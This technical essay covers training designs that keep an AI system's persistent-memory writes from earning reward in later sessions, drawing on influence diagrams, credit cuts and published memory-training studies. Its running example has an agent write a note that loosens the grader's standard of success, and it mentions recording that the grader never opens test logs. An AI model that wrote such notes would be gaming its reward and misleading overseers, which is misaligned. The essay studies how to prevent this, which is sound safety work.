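# Training designs that stop an AI system from being rewarded through its own memory writes

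## How a memory write can earn reward in later sessions

A language model on its own carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Developers give it persistent memory by attaching a store of text, or of numerical vectors that encode text. The system can add notes to the store in one conversation and receives parts of the store as input in later ones, so the notes affect its later work. If developers also train the system on how well that later work scores, it can earn reward for writing any note that raises the score, whether the note helps it do the work better, as a correct record of a deadline does, or only makes the work easier to score well on.

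Researchers have published several training designs that could stop a system from earning reward this way. Most come from work on related problems, mainly agents that tamper with their own reward signal and recommender systems that shift their users' opinions, so applying them to memory takes some care and a few defined terms. A *session* is one bounded interaction, scored on its own, after which only the model's weights and the *memory store* persist. A *memory write* is any output that adds to, changes or deletes part of the store. The policy is the trained model, seen as a rule for choosing outputs. It is the *writer* when it produces memory writes and the *reader* when it acts on what the store contains. The writer and reader are often the same weights at different times. *Later reward* is reward earned in sessions after the one in which a write was made.

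### Memory in the assistants of 2026

Persistent memory was an ordinary product feature by 2026. Anthropic's assistant Claude saves short topic files while the user chats. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, chat and Cowork, the company's tool for delegated tasks, share these files, and the feature is on by default for individual users. Users can read, edit and delete the files. Deleting a chat does not delete the memory entries saved from it, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

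ChatGPT relies on a background process that synthesises a memory from many past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* contrasts this with the saved memories of 2024, which the model wrote only during a conversation and usually only on a strong cue such as "remember". OpenAI improved the process again in June 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. The model that writes a memory and the model that reads it can also come from different companies. Google's *Make the switch* invites users to have a rival assistant summarise their preferences and to paste the summary into Gemini, which saves it for later chats.

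Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory for developers who build their own agents. Memories are files that several agents can share, and a log records which agent and session each one came from. Anthropic describes this memory as "optimized against internal benchmarks for long-running agents that improve across sessions". That could mean training the model or tuning the software around it, but either would involve selecting for results in later sessions.

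Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the general loop as two equations, given here with the operations spelled out:

> aₜ = π(xₜ, Read(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)
>
> Mₜ₊₁ = Update(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the policy π chooses an action aₜ based on the current input xₜ, whatever it retrieves from memory Mₜ, and its active goals gₜ. The update then produces the next memory from the old one, the input, the action, environment feedback oₜ, and any reward-like signal rₜ. Because actions determine what enters memory and memory shapes later actions, one bad write can affect many steps. Since the update includes rₜ, memory can also record what scored well.

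### A diagram of one write

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of decisions, chance events and rewards, with arrows for causal influence and for information. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw decisions as squares, rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles. A solid arrow means that one variable can causally affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision means that the agent has that information when it decides. The arrows never form a loop. For a single memory write the smallest useful diagram is a chain:

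> write → memory store ⇢ later action → later reward

The writer's decision in session 1 changes the memory store. In session 2 the reader receives the store (the dotted arrow) and acts, and its action affects the reward for that session. In some systems, whatever scores session 2 also reads the store, so the diagram needs another arrow directly from the store to the session 2 reward.

That extra arrow has a counterpart in a deployed product. Anthropic offers developers a separate grader that checks an agent's work against a rubric, in its own context window so that the agent's reasoning can't influence it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the writing tool Spiral uses this grader to score each draft against editorial principles and the user's voice, both of which the rubric pulls from memory. Spiral uses the grades at run time to decide which drafts to return,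 not as a training reward. If a developer did train an agent on such grades and the agent could edit that part of memory, its memory writes could change the criteria used to reward it, as the extra arrow describes.

The chain contains a *causal channel* and a *control incentive*, which are easy to confuse. The causal channel is that what the writer stores changes what happens later, which is true of any memory that works. The control incentive is that influencing the store is a way to get more reward, so training pushes the writer towards whichever influence earns the most. "Incentive" here describes the reward and the causal structure, and does not imply that the model wants or plans anything. A policy can learn by trial and error to write notes that increase reward, as long as training occasionally samples such notes.

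When a memory system follows hard-coded rules, its notes affect later sessions as much as any others would, but no reward acts on the choice of note. Du's examples of such rules include summarising every so many turns and expiring records after a set number of days. An incentive to write notes that earn reward later can appear once developers train the writing itself. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys reinforcement-learning systems that do this by treating adding, updating and deleting notes as actions to optimise for long-term reward.

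### The test for a control incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the exact definition. They use the longer name "instrumental control incentive"; *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) has the short one. Take a decision, a variable X that the decision might influence, and the total reward U. Write X_d for the value X would have if the agent had chosen d, and U(X_d) for the total reward if X took that value while everything else still followed from the agent's actual choice. The agent has a control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy π* and given the information available at the decision,

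> E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

To test for a control incentive over a variable X, one replaces X with the value it would have had under a different decision, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether expected reward changes. This excludes side effects that don't affect reward. For example, a system might lengthen its memory store every session, but it has no control incentive over the length if no reward depends on it.

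A designer seldom has the numbers needed to run that check. Everitt and colleagues therefore prove a criterion that needs only the graph. **A control incentive over X is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a reward.** In the chain above, a path runs from the write through the memory store to the later reward, so a control incentive over the store is possible. If a designer breaks every such path, the incentive is impossible, whatever the numbers are and however capable the agent becomes.

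Everitt and colleagues hold in the reward-tampering paper that a diagram can establish that an incentive is absent but never that one is present, because an arrow means only that one variable *may* depend on another. A diagram also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. The arrows have to be right, too. If a designer overlooks that the grader reads the store, the design will pass a test that should have flagged it.

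The theorem also does not directly cover memory, because it applies to diagrams with one decision and the chain has two, the write and the later action. The usual workaround is to fix the reader's policy and treat the later action as a chance event. When the same weights both write and read, the resulting analysis holds only for the current weights, because each training update also changes the reader's policy.

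### A running example

Suppose a coding agent works on one project in two sessions. The numbers in this example are invented. The reward for session 1 is 1 whatever the agent writes to memory, so that reward doesn't favor one note over another. The *worth* of session 2 is how good the work is by the standard the developers had in mind, and its *score* is the reward the grader issues.

| Note written in session 1 | Session 1 reward | Worth of session 2 | Score of session 2 | Total reward |
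|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Accurate project record | 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Loosened standard of success | 1 | 3 | 9 | 10 |

The project record lists where things are and which fixes have already failed, which helps the reader do better work in session 2. The loosened standard might be a note that the team accepts a feature once the code compiles. With that note in its input, the reader does less than it would have done with no memory, so its work deserves a 3. But the grader uses the same note to determine what the project requires, finds that the work meets that requirement, and gives it a 9.

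Ordinary training credits the write with the reward from both sessions. The total is 5 for no note, 8 for the project record and 10 for the loosened standard, so training favours the loosened standard. Under the exact definition, there is a control incentive over the store, because replacing the store this write leaves with the one that no note would have left lowers the total from 10 to 5. If the grader had given the loosened standard a 6, its total would have been 7 and training would have favoured the project record, even though every arrow in the diagram would have been the same.

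It helps to draw the store as two variables, the project record and the standard of success. The record affects the later reward only through the reader's action, while the standard also affects it through the grader. Under the graphical test, a control incentive is possible for both variables, so deciding which influence is acceptable takes a judgement from outside the graph. The standard of success is the one to protect because it is a *delicate state*, a part of the world that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence.

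Earlier work on these diagrams helps somewhat to tell the two apart. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes incentives for direct control from incentives for information. Its example is a system that recommends a calorie intake based on a step counter. Getting the user to exercise more would raise fitness directly, while updating the counter's firmware would raise it only by giving the system better data for its next recommendation. Writing an accurate project record resembles updating the firmware, whereas loosening a standard that the grader reads is direct control. One consequence of the distinction, drawn in the reward-tampering paper, is that if every path from a variable to reward passes through one of the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative.

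A simple fix might be to stop the grader from reading the memory store. This would work in the example, because a false standard would then mislead only the reader. I wouldn't expect it to work in general, for two reasons that are fairly clear from the diagrams.

A note can raise a later session's score without improving the work, for example by recording that the grader never opens the test logs. A grader also often needs the memory store to grade correctly. If a user has explained once how the team defines its metrics, a grader without that definition will mark correct work as wrong.

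### What a design has to achieve

A training design for memory must remove the harmful incentive, so that the writer no longer earns reward by influencing the standard of success or anything else it should leave alone. The system must still learn to write useful notes and to use them when it reads them.

*Agent Incentives* gives an example that doesn't involve memory. A recommender chooses posts, the posts affect the user's opinions, and both posts and opinions affect clicks. If the recommender is rewarded for clicks, it can earn reward by changing opinions, and it may gain by stirring up strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Changes in the user's opinions then no longer affect the reward, but the recommender still learns to serve content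 the user wants. The redesign changes only the reward, so the posts still change opinions. It also depends on the model predicting what the user would have clicked before the posts changed their opinions. If the model's training data already reflect opinions shifted by earlier posts, that influence affects the reward again through the predictions.

Memory is harder to handle than user opinions. A recommender can still do its job when its reward leaves out user opinions, but a project record is valuable because it changes the later session. A design that blocks all reward passing through the memory store therefore removes the reward for the useful record as well as for the loosened standard.

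Agents would perform much worse without memory. On MemoryArena, a benchmark of tasks that depend on one another across sessions, Du reports that task completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when an agent with only a long context window replaced one with active memory. The online retailer Rakuten credits memory in Anthropic's managed agents with 97% fewer first-pass errors, but this comes from a customer testimonial in a product announcement, so it deserves less weight.

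In the running example, deleting the store removes the incentive, but session 2 is then worth 4 instead of the 7 it would be worth with an accurate record. Giving all three notes the same reward also removes the incentive, but then no reward steers the writer towards the accurate record. The writer may still write the loosened standard by accident, so the outcome depends on whether the standard has *stability*, meaning that unrewarded influence is unlikely to harm it.

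## Rewarding memory writes by how well later questions are answered

Researchers who train a model to write memory mostly let it write, ask questions that need the stored information, and reward the writes when the answers are right. *Learning to Remember* (2026) uses the simplest version of this method. The model writes memory in some sessions and answers questions in others, and each memory session receives the average score of the question sessions, plus a term for making valid tool calls. Nothing in this design limits how a write can earn reward through its effect on later sessions. How much performance a protective design gives up depends on how much rewarding writes this way improves performance, and on how much of that improvement needs reward from far in the future.

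### Memory-R1: one write, one question

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains two models. A memory manager receives new information from a conversation, along with related entries from the memory store, and chooses to add, update or delete an entry, or to do nothing. An answering model receives a question and 60 retrieved entries, picks out the relevant ones and answers. To train the manager, the researchers freeze the answering model, apply the manager's operation to the store and ask a question. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to label the right operation.

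In one example, a user says they adopted a dog, Buddy, and later mentions adopting another, Scout. The untrained manager treated this as a contradiction and deleted the entry for Buddy. The trained manager updated the entry to cover both dogs, so the system could answer how many dogs the user had.

The better of their two training methods was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same input and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If sample i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

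> Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The training set has only 152 questions, all from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations that span up to 35 sessions. For each turn, another model builds a temporary store from the preceding turns, the manager makes its write, and the reward depends on the answer to a question linked to that same turn. The reward therefore doesn't measure how useful the entry remains over later sessions.

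The main score is F1, which measures word overlap between the answer and the reference on a scale from 0 to 100. On the LoCoMo test questions, training raised F1 from 24.2 to 40.5 for a model with 3 billion parameters, from 29.4 to 41.3 for one with 7 billion, and from 36.9 to 44.4 for one with 14 billion. On LongMemEval, a benchmark outside the training data, training raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 31.3 to 45.2. These figures include the effect of training the answering model, so they overstate the manager's own contribution.

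Yan and colleagues also trained the same two roles without any reward, by having them imitate transcripts from GPT-5. On LoCoMo, the Llama version trained by imitation reached an F1 of 42.8, compared with 45.0 with GRPO and 41.1 with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method. Mem0, an existing memory system that prompts an untrained model to choose among the same four operations, scored 30.4. Imitation therefore achieved 12.4 of the 14.6 points by which the best reward-trained version beat Mem0. But imitation requires a good teacher model, and the developer of the strongest model may not have one.

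### Mem-α: scoring the final memory

Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, wait until the end. Their writer, a 4-billion-parameter model, reads a sequence of text chunks and can insert, update or delete entries after each. Once it has read everything, a fixed keyword search and a frozen answering model use the final memory to answer questions about the whole sequence. The reward for the writes at step t is

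> rₜ = r₁ + r₂,ₜ + βr₃ + γr₄,ₜ

The term r₁ is the accuracy of the answers, and every write in the sequence receives the same r₁. r₂ is the share of the step's function calls that run without error, and r₃ is higher when the memory is shorter relative to the text. r₄ comes from another language model, which judges whether each operation is valid. β is 0.05 and γ is 0.1 in the configuration with the best reported average.

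Wang and colleagues trained on 562 of the 4,139 instances they had compiled, which took three days on 32 GPUs. On validation tasks, the untrained writer averaged 0.389, and GPT-4.1-mini, a stronger model using the same memory tools, averaged 0.517. Wang and colleagues report an average of 0.642 for the trained writer, but its seven task scores average 0.619. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) also give 0.619 for this system in *Fine-Mem*. On MemoryAgentBench, a separate benchmark, the trained writer scored 0.592, against 0.502 for a system that simply retrieves two chunks of the original text. Some of the benchmark's inputs exceeded 400,000 tokens, although no training input exceeded 30,000.

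The answering model never changed, so the entire gain comes from better memory writing. About a third of the gain comes from the validity check on individual writes rather than from the later questions. When Wang and colleagues removed that check by setting γ to zero, the average fell to 0.543, which is still far above the untrained writer.

### Memory-R2: comparing like with like

Giving every write the same final score is a problem when a conversation has many sessions. Suppose a model works through the same 32-session conversation several times, and only some of the attempts store the user's employer in session 1. By session 20, the attempts are writing into different stores. An attempt that makes an excellent update in session 20 can still fail a question because the employer is missing, and GRPO will then penalize that update too. GRPO's comparison is fair only if the attempts faced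 the same situation, but each attempt's earlier writes change the memory it works with later.

Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-R2*, deal with this by scoring writes in two ways. A single 7-billion-parameter model plays two roles, extracting facts from the conversation and editing the store, while a frozen 120-billion-parameter model answers the questions. The training data are two LoCoMo conversations with 328 questions between them. Write Qₜ for the questions whose evidence lies in session t, Mₜ for the store just after session t, and M_T for the store after the last session. R is the average F1 on a set of questions, minus a penalty if the store outgrows a size budget. The rewards for session t are

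> global: R(M_T, Qₜ)
>
> local: R(Mₜ, Qₜ)

For the global branch, the model works through the whole conversation 16 times, and the questions are answered from the final store of each run. For the local branch, the researchers pick some sessions at random and have the model replay each one alone four times. All four replays start from the same cached copy of the store, taken just before that session, and are scored immediately.

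Both branches ask about the same facts, but the global reward also depends on whether those facts survive every later edit. Even the global reward is narrower than full later reward, because writes in session 3 earn credit for answers to questions about session 3 but none for helping the model understand something in session 20.

The researchers also lengthen the training conversations in stages, from 8 sessions to 16 to 32, and start each stage from the best model of the stage before. Their ablations, which remove one component at a time, gave these results on LoCoMo:

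| Training | F1 | Required evidence missing from the store |
|---|---|---|
| Both branches, staged lengths | 49.67 | 6.7% |
| Global branch only, staged lengths | 46.62 | 10.2% |
| Both branches, 32 sessions from the start | 24.12 | 46.5% |

Removing the local branch lowered F1 by about three points out of 100, well outside the spread between repeated runs of the full method (a standard deviation of 0.6). Removing the stages, so that training used long conversations from the start, lowered it far more. In that run, F1 on validation data rose to 47 and then fell to 27, as early mistakes in the store spoiled later sessions. The same answering model scores 30.6 with memory from an untrained writer, so this training left the memory worse than no training.

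Yan and colleagues also separate the effect of training the memory from that of training the answerer. Training the memory raised F1 from 30.6 to 49.7 with the large frozen answerer, and from 26.4 to 45.2 with an untrained 7-billion-parameter answerer. The gain of about 19 points in both cases is probably the cleanest measurement of how much rewarding memory writes improves a system.

Memory-R2 doesn't settle how much of the reward has to be distant. The researchers removed the local branch, which gives immediate reward, but never the global branch, which gives distant reward. Their result therefore shows that immediate reward helps when added to distant reward, but not whether it would have been enough alone, which is what matters for a design that cuts credit at the session boundary. Memory-R1 comes close to a local-only system, and it scored 43.1 against 50.6 for Memory-R2 with the same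 7-billion-parameter base. But the two systems differ in too many other ways for that gap to measure the value of distant reward.

### How far ahead the reward has to look

Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, explain why a final score alone is a poor way to train a model's memory writes. A note from an early session may matter only when a much later question asks about it, and most notes are never asked about. If every write receives the final score, useless writes are rewarded when the model succeeds, and good writes are penalised when a single bad one causes a failure. With all-or-nothing marking, every attempt in a small group often gets the same score, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. A reward that only tests recall also favours storing everything. *Uni-Mem* (2026) also criticises sparse rewards spread over hundreds of memory operations.

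The remedy developed at Tencent is to ask many more questions, and to ask them sooner. The memory writer handles chunks of about ten conversational turns, grouped into windows of up to five chunks. After each window, a frozen model answers questions about what each chunk introduced and questions that combine several chunks. For the combined questions, a judge model identifies which chunk's facts the answer recovered, and the writes for that chunk get the credit. "Trap" questions check that the writer did not store content such as the assistant's generic encouragement, and a separate penalty discourages storing too much.

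No write receives reward from any later window. The best store from one window becomes the starting point for the next, but an error that surfaces only in a later window can't be traced back to the write that caused it. Fei and colleagues list this as a limitation. The reward horizon is therefore short, although a window can span several sessions. The trained writer still averaged 55.49% across four memory systems, up from 47.66% for its base model and slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 54.62%.

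Some of that gain comes from an earlier training stage, in which the writer learned to match a larger teacher model. Fei and colleagues ran no controlled ablations, so the size of the question-based reward's contribution is unknown. The reward probably added something, because the final model outscored the teacher, which averaged 51.63%.

Other groups have varied the mix of immediate and final reward more directly. Ma and colleagues generate five questions about each chunk and test the writer on those and on questions about the whole sequence. *MemBuilder* (2026) similarly asks synthetic questions after every session. In *Look Back to Reason Forward*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a model that sees a question first and then reads thousands of documents to answer it. The immediate reward mainly measures how much more of the reference answer's wording appears in the model's memory or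 in what it retrieves.

| Work | Measure | Final reward only | Immediate reward added | Mostly immediate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, Bahloul and colleagues | F1 on LoCoMo | 46.62 | 49.67 | – |
| Ma and colleagues | Average of two benchmarks | 0.627 | 0.639 | – |
| Shi and colleagues | Accuracy with 6,400 documents | 63.3% | 66.1% | 52.0% |

Adding some immediate reward helped in all three. In the one experiment that gave it most of the weight, accuracy fell well below that of final reward alone. Word overlap is a crude guide to whether a note will be useful, though, and the Tencent questions are a much better one. Immediate reward seems to work better the more closely its questions match what someone will ask later.

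Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, test the horizon most directly, although within single documents and not across sessions. Their writer reads a scientific paper chunk by chunk and keeps rewriting a note of at most 256 tokens. A frozen reader uses the note to help extract entities and relations from each chunk. Let F(t, j) be how well the reader does on chunk j when it has the note as it stood after chunk t. The credit for rewrite t is

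> MGₜ = Σ_{j ≥ t} [F(t, j) − F(t−1, j)]

which is the improvement over the previous version of the note, summed over the current chunk and every later one. Training then adds up these credits for the current rewrite and all that follow. Tang and colleagues compare this with rewarding only the final document score, with rewarding the raw scores on the remaining chunks, and with a short-sighted version that measures each rewrite's improvement only on the chunk in hand. Only the full version consistently beat giving the reader no memory at all. With it, F1 on entities rose to 51.3, from 37.8 with the untrained writer's notes and 39.2 with no notes, while the average note shrank from 202 tokens to 43.

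Subtracting the old note's score does not guard against manipulative notes, because the subtracted amount depends only on the note as it was before the writer acted and so is the same for every rewrite the writer might choose. Tang and colleagues prove that the subtraction leaves the expected training gradient unchanged. It affects only the noise. In the coding-agent example, subtracting the no-note total of 5 from every total would still leave the loosened standard ahead of the accurate record by 5 to 3. *HiMPO* (2026) also scores an answer under both the updated and the previous memory.

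### What the writer can influence

The experiments above give the writer few ways to manipulate its reward. In Memory-R1 and Memory-R2, the conversation is a recording, the questions and reference answers exist before the writer starts, and the answering model is frozen while the writer trains. The score compares the wording of the model's answer with that of the reference answer, so a note can affect reward only by changing what the frozen model answers, apart from the size penalty in Memory-R2. The writer still has a control incentive over the store, but it mostly favours notes that lead to correct answers. The loosened standard from the running example would not increase reward here, because the grader does not use the store to decide what counts as correct.

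The writer could still learn to exploit quirks of the model that reads its notes, but that doesn't seem to have happened much. Memory-R2's training gain was nearly the same with an answering model that wasn't used in training, and Tang and colleagues report that their writer's notes also helped models it hadn't trained with. Storing too much is a more realistic problem, which is why most of these systems penalise length.

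In an experiment on the answering model in Memory-R1, Yan, Yang and colleagues based the reward on a judge model's verdict instead of exact matching. The judge's scores rose from 57.5 to 63.6, but F1 fell from 41.1 to 33.7 because the answers became long and descriptive. When asked whether two people had studied together, the model trained on exact matches answered "Yes", while the model trained with the judge added an explanation. Both were right, so this is a mild case, but the model had adapted to what its grader rewarded. A memory writer rewarded by the same judge could similarly learn to store notes that lead the answering model to give answers the judge scores highly.

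Some graders, such as the validity check in Mem-α, also read what the writer produces, so wording that makes an operation look valid can raise its reward even if the entry is never useful. Fei and colleagues don't show the retrieved memory to their judge or the reference answers to the answering model. Stored text can then reach the judge only if the frozen answering model repeats it. A developer can't separate the grader from the store this cleanly if the grader must use the store to determine what the user wants.

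Shi and colleagues point out that in their task, unlike in most reinforcement learning, the incoming documents are the same whatever the model does. A live user, however, reacts to the answers and decides what to ask next. If an assistant records that a user is happy with a short summary, the user may get summaries from then on, stop asking for the full analysis, and give good ratings to work that is easier to do. Training on those ratings would reinforce writing the note, whether or not it was true when the assistant wrote it.

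## Cutting credit at the session boundary, and how the incentive can return

A developer can prevent training from reinforcing such a note by excluding all reward from later sessions from the training signal for memory writes. This *credit cut* doesn't require anyone to decide which notes are harmful, and the grader can still read the memory store. But developers can easily undo it by accident, because several common training methods bring the later reward back in.

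### The cut in the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning usually trains language models with a policy gradient. The model samples an output, and the training step multiplies the gradient of that output's log-probability by the reward that followed, so outputs with high reward become more likely. Suppose that in session 1 the model sees input x₁, makes a memory write w and earns r₁. In session 2 it sees input x₂ and the store m, takes an action a and earns r₂. Ordinary training on both sessions follows the gradient

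> E[∇log π(w | x₁) · (r₁ + r₂) + ∇log π(a | x₂, m) · r₂]

The second term leaves out r₁ because nothing the model does in session 2 can change it. The credit cut drops r₂ from the first term:

> E[∇log π(w | x₁) · r₁ + ∇log π(a | x₂, m) · r₂]

The reader still learns from r₂, with the real store in its input. The writer learns only from the session in which it wrote.

For longer sequences, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, use a return that contains the cut as a special case. Their agent makes several attempts at a task and carries written reflections from one attempt to the next. Leaving aside a discount within each attempt, the return for an action in attempt n is

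> Gₙ = (reward from the rest of attempt n) + Σ_{k > n} γ^(k−n) · (reward from attempt k)

Reward from every later attempt counts in full when γ = 1 and not at all when γ = 0, the setting that cuts credit.

Some assistants, such as ChatGPT, build memory in the background from whole chats. Any sentence the model writes in session 1 can end up in memory, so the cut has to cover all the model's output in that session, not just explicit commands to save a note.

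When credit is cut at the session boundary, all three options in the running example have a return of 1 instead of 5, 8 or 10, so each has an advantage of zero in GRPO. Training no longer favours the loosened standard, but it doesn't favour the accurate record either. Even a small penalty in session 1 would then teach the model to stop keeping notes. For example, if the developer penalises long outputs and the penalty for a note is 0.1, writing no note scores 1 and writing either note scores 0.9.

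### Stop-gradient works on vectors but not on text

The cut takes a different form when the memory consists of vectors. Suppose the writer computes a vector m directly from its input and its weights θ, and L₂ is the loss in session 2. By the chain rule,

> dL₂/dθ = ∂L₂/∂θ + (∂L₂/∂m) · (∂m/∂θ)

The first term trains the reader to make better use of the vector it receives, and the second trains the writer to produce vectors that lower the later loss. For vector memory, cutting credit needs only a *stop-gradient* on m, which passes the vector's value forward but blocks derivatives from flowing back through it. This removes the second term and keeps the first.

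With text memory, the second term is absent. The writer samples discrete words, and no derivative flows through that sampling, so a stop-gradient on the stored text changes nothing. The later reward, r₂, still affects the writer because it is part of the return that multiplies ∇log π(w), so a developer has to remove it from that return. A system that stores both text and learned vectors needs both the stop-gradient and the change to the return.

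Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much performance a model loses from a stop-gradient within single texts. At each word, a transformer computes hidden states that feed into its computation at every later word, much as a vector memory would. Ordinary training sends gradients from later predictions back into those states, so it can produce *pre-caching*, in which the model computes features that are useless now but helpful later. The alternative is *breadcrumbs*, in which features that help with the present word also happen to help with later ones. A stop-gradient on past hidden states removes the training signal for pre-caching but does not prevent breadcrumbs.

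For GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, the stop-gradient raised the loss from 3.28 to 3.40. Removing all access to earlier words raised it to 5.33, so the model with the stop-gradient kept about 94% of the benefit of those words. The stop-gradient did much more harm on an artificial task that required preparation. The answer at some positions was a sum of ten functions of earlier inputs, which a small model could produce only by computing each function when its input arrived. Ordinary training reached a loss between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often the sum came up. With the stop-gradient, the loss was between 0.97 and 1.26, and a model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26. In language models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the stop-gradient raised the loss more as the models got larger.

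For memory stores, this suggests that the harm from cutting credit depends on the kind of note. An agent may write a to-do list to get through session 1, and that list can also help in session 2, even though the agent gets no reward for that help. A hand-over note written after the work is finished has no use in session 1. Like the artificial task, it is only preparation, so training with the gradient cut would not teach a model to write it well.

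### What the writer stops keeping

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence of how a short reward horizon affects text memory. Its system, ShadowMem, guards an agent against attacks that unfold over many steps. In one such attack, a user asks the agent to find a confidential document, then look up an outside contact, then email the document to that contact. Each request looks harmless by itself.

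A single model with 4 billion parameters plays two roles in ShadowMem. As memory manager, it updates a short security record at every turn. As judge, it reads the record and approves or rejects the agent's next action. The reward for the memory update at turn t is

> R(mₜ) = Σ_{k ≥ t} γ^(k−t) · [1 if judgement k is correct, otherwise 0]

plus penalties for bad formatting and excessive length. With γ = 0, an update earns reward only for the judgement that comes straight after it. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes the manager discard details that don't matter yet, such as an early sign of an attack that becomes dangerous several turns later. They trained the system with different values of γ and tested it on attacks of this kind:

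| Discount γ | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (current judgement only) | 12.5% | 94.4% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 8.3% | 94.4% |
| 0.99 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

The direction of the results fits the argument, but the evidence is weak. The attack success rates in these tests are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, so the difference between 8.3% and 12.5% could be a single attack. In a second setting, where the attacker planted instructions in web pages and messages, γ = 0 had no clear drawback. Only 0.7% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 56.8% of harmless tasks, compared with 51.4% to 59.5% for values of γ up to 0.75. Weighting distant judgements almost as heavily as near ones did worst in both settings. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the reward, so a long horizon has drawbacks too.

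ShadowMem with γ = 0 also removes less credit than a cut at the session boundary. The judge reads each update immediately, so the manager still earns reward for one use of what it wrote. Under such a cut, an assistant that writes a note at the end of a session would earn no reward for any later use of it.

Jiang and colleagues ran a comparison that comes closer to separate sessions. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), MineSweeper, and Webshop (a simulated online store), using a method that trains each reflection on the reward from later attempts. They compared this model with one trained on single attempts, which they tested both without memory and with reflections and earlier attempts in its input. The figures are the shares of tasks solved within three attempts.

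| Training and memory | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempts, no memory | 44.1% | 55.1% | 75.2% |
| Single attempts, memory added for the test | 47.9% | 60.4% | 74.0% |
| Reward from later attempts, with memory | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

Adding memory to a model that had never trained with it helped a little on two tasks and hurt slightly on the third. Training across attempts helped much more. But that difference overstates how much a credit cut would hurt performance, because a model trained with the cut would still practice reading real memories, and the single-attempt model had no such training. The written reflections matter too. When Jiang and colleagues trained across attempts, success on Sokoban was 34.8% with only the raw record of earlier attempts as memory and 56.4% with only the reflections. Under a credit cut, the reflections would get no training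 signal, because the agent writes them after an attempt has ended.

### One reward for the whole run

A developer might accept weaker notes in return for safety, but the cut then has to work in practice. It fails most simply when the trainer gives one reward to everything the model wrote. Standard GRPO does this, as Wang and colleagues point out. It assigns a single reward to the whole trajectory and treats all its tokens the same. If the trajectory contains two sessions, the write in session 1 receives r₁ + r₂.

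Some systems spread the reward across a boundary on purpose. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, trained a web-research agent that can clear its own context. Before a reset, the agent writes its plan and the facts it has verified into a memory. The next episode starts with only the instructions, the question and that memory. A language model marks the final answer, and the trainer copies the resulting reward to every earlier episode:

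> Rᵢʲ = Rᵢ for every episode j of run i

Zhu and colleagues want this because it teaches the agent to write good checkpoints. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's accuracy on GAIA, a benchmark for research assistants, only slightly, from 41.6% after imitation training to 42.8%. On the hardest questions, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 19.8%, but there were only 12 of them. In the running example, a developer who reused the same trainer for real sessions would bring the loosened standard's return back to 10.

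Computing a separate return for each session fixes most of this, but the normalisation step also needs care. Zhu and colleagues take the average and standard deviation over all episodes for a question. If a developer kept that pooling while giving each session its own reward, r₂ would still enter the advantage of a session 1 write through the average. The developer can avoid this by comparing session 1 rewards only with each other.

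The software also has to decide where one session ends. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) describes a memory system that assigns credit within episodes, which correspond to sessions here. When a user sends a follow-up or a correction, the system can extend the last episode so that the new evidence revises the credit for that episode. This is a sensible way to learn from corrections, but when credit is supposed to be cut at the session boundary, every extension lets in reward that the agent earned after writing its note. The note may also have influenced whether the user made a correction at all.

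A reward assigned to session 1 can still depend on what happens much later, for example if r₁ includes whether the user comes back within a month. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes this point about recommender systems that look short-sighted but optimise long-term metrics. With repeated retraining, the best measure of such a system's effective horizon may be the longest horizon in any metric it optimises. Cutting credit at the session boundary therefore works only if each session's reward is final when the session closes.

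### Value estimates that cross the boundary

Many training methods don't wait for all the reward to arrive. They train a *value function* V to predict how much reward is still to come from a given situation, and they use the prediction in place of the missing reward. This is *bootstrapping*. If it continues across the boundary, the advantage of a write at the end of session 1 is

> A = r₁ + V(x₂, m) − V(x₁)

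Even if the developer has removed r₂ from the return, V(x₂, m) predicts r₂ and depends on the store. In the running example, an accurate value function would predict 9 for a session that starts with the loosened standard, 7 for one with the project record and 4 for one with no note. Adding r₁ restores the old totals of 10, 8 and 5. The prediction affects the writer in the same way as the reward it replaced, at least for the kinds of notes the value function was trained on.

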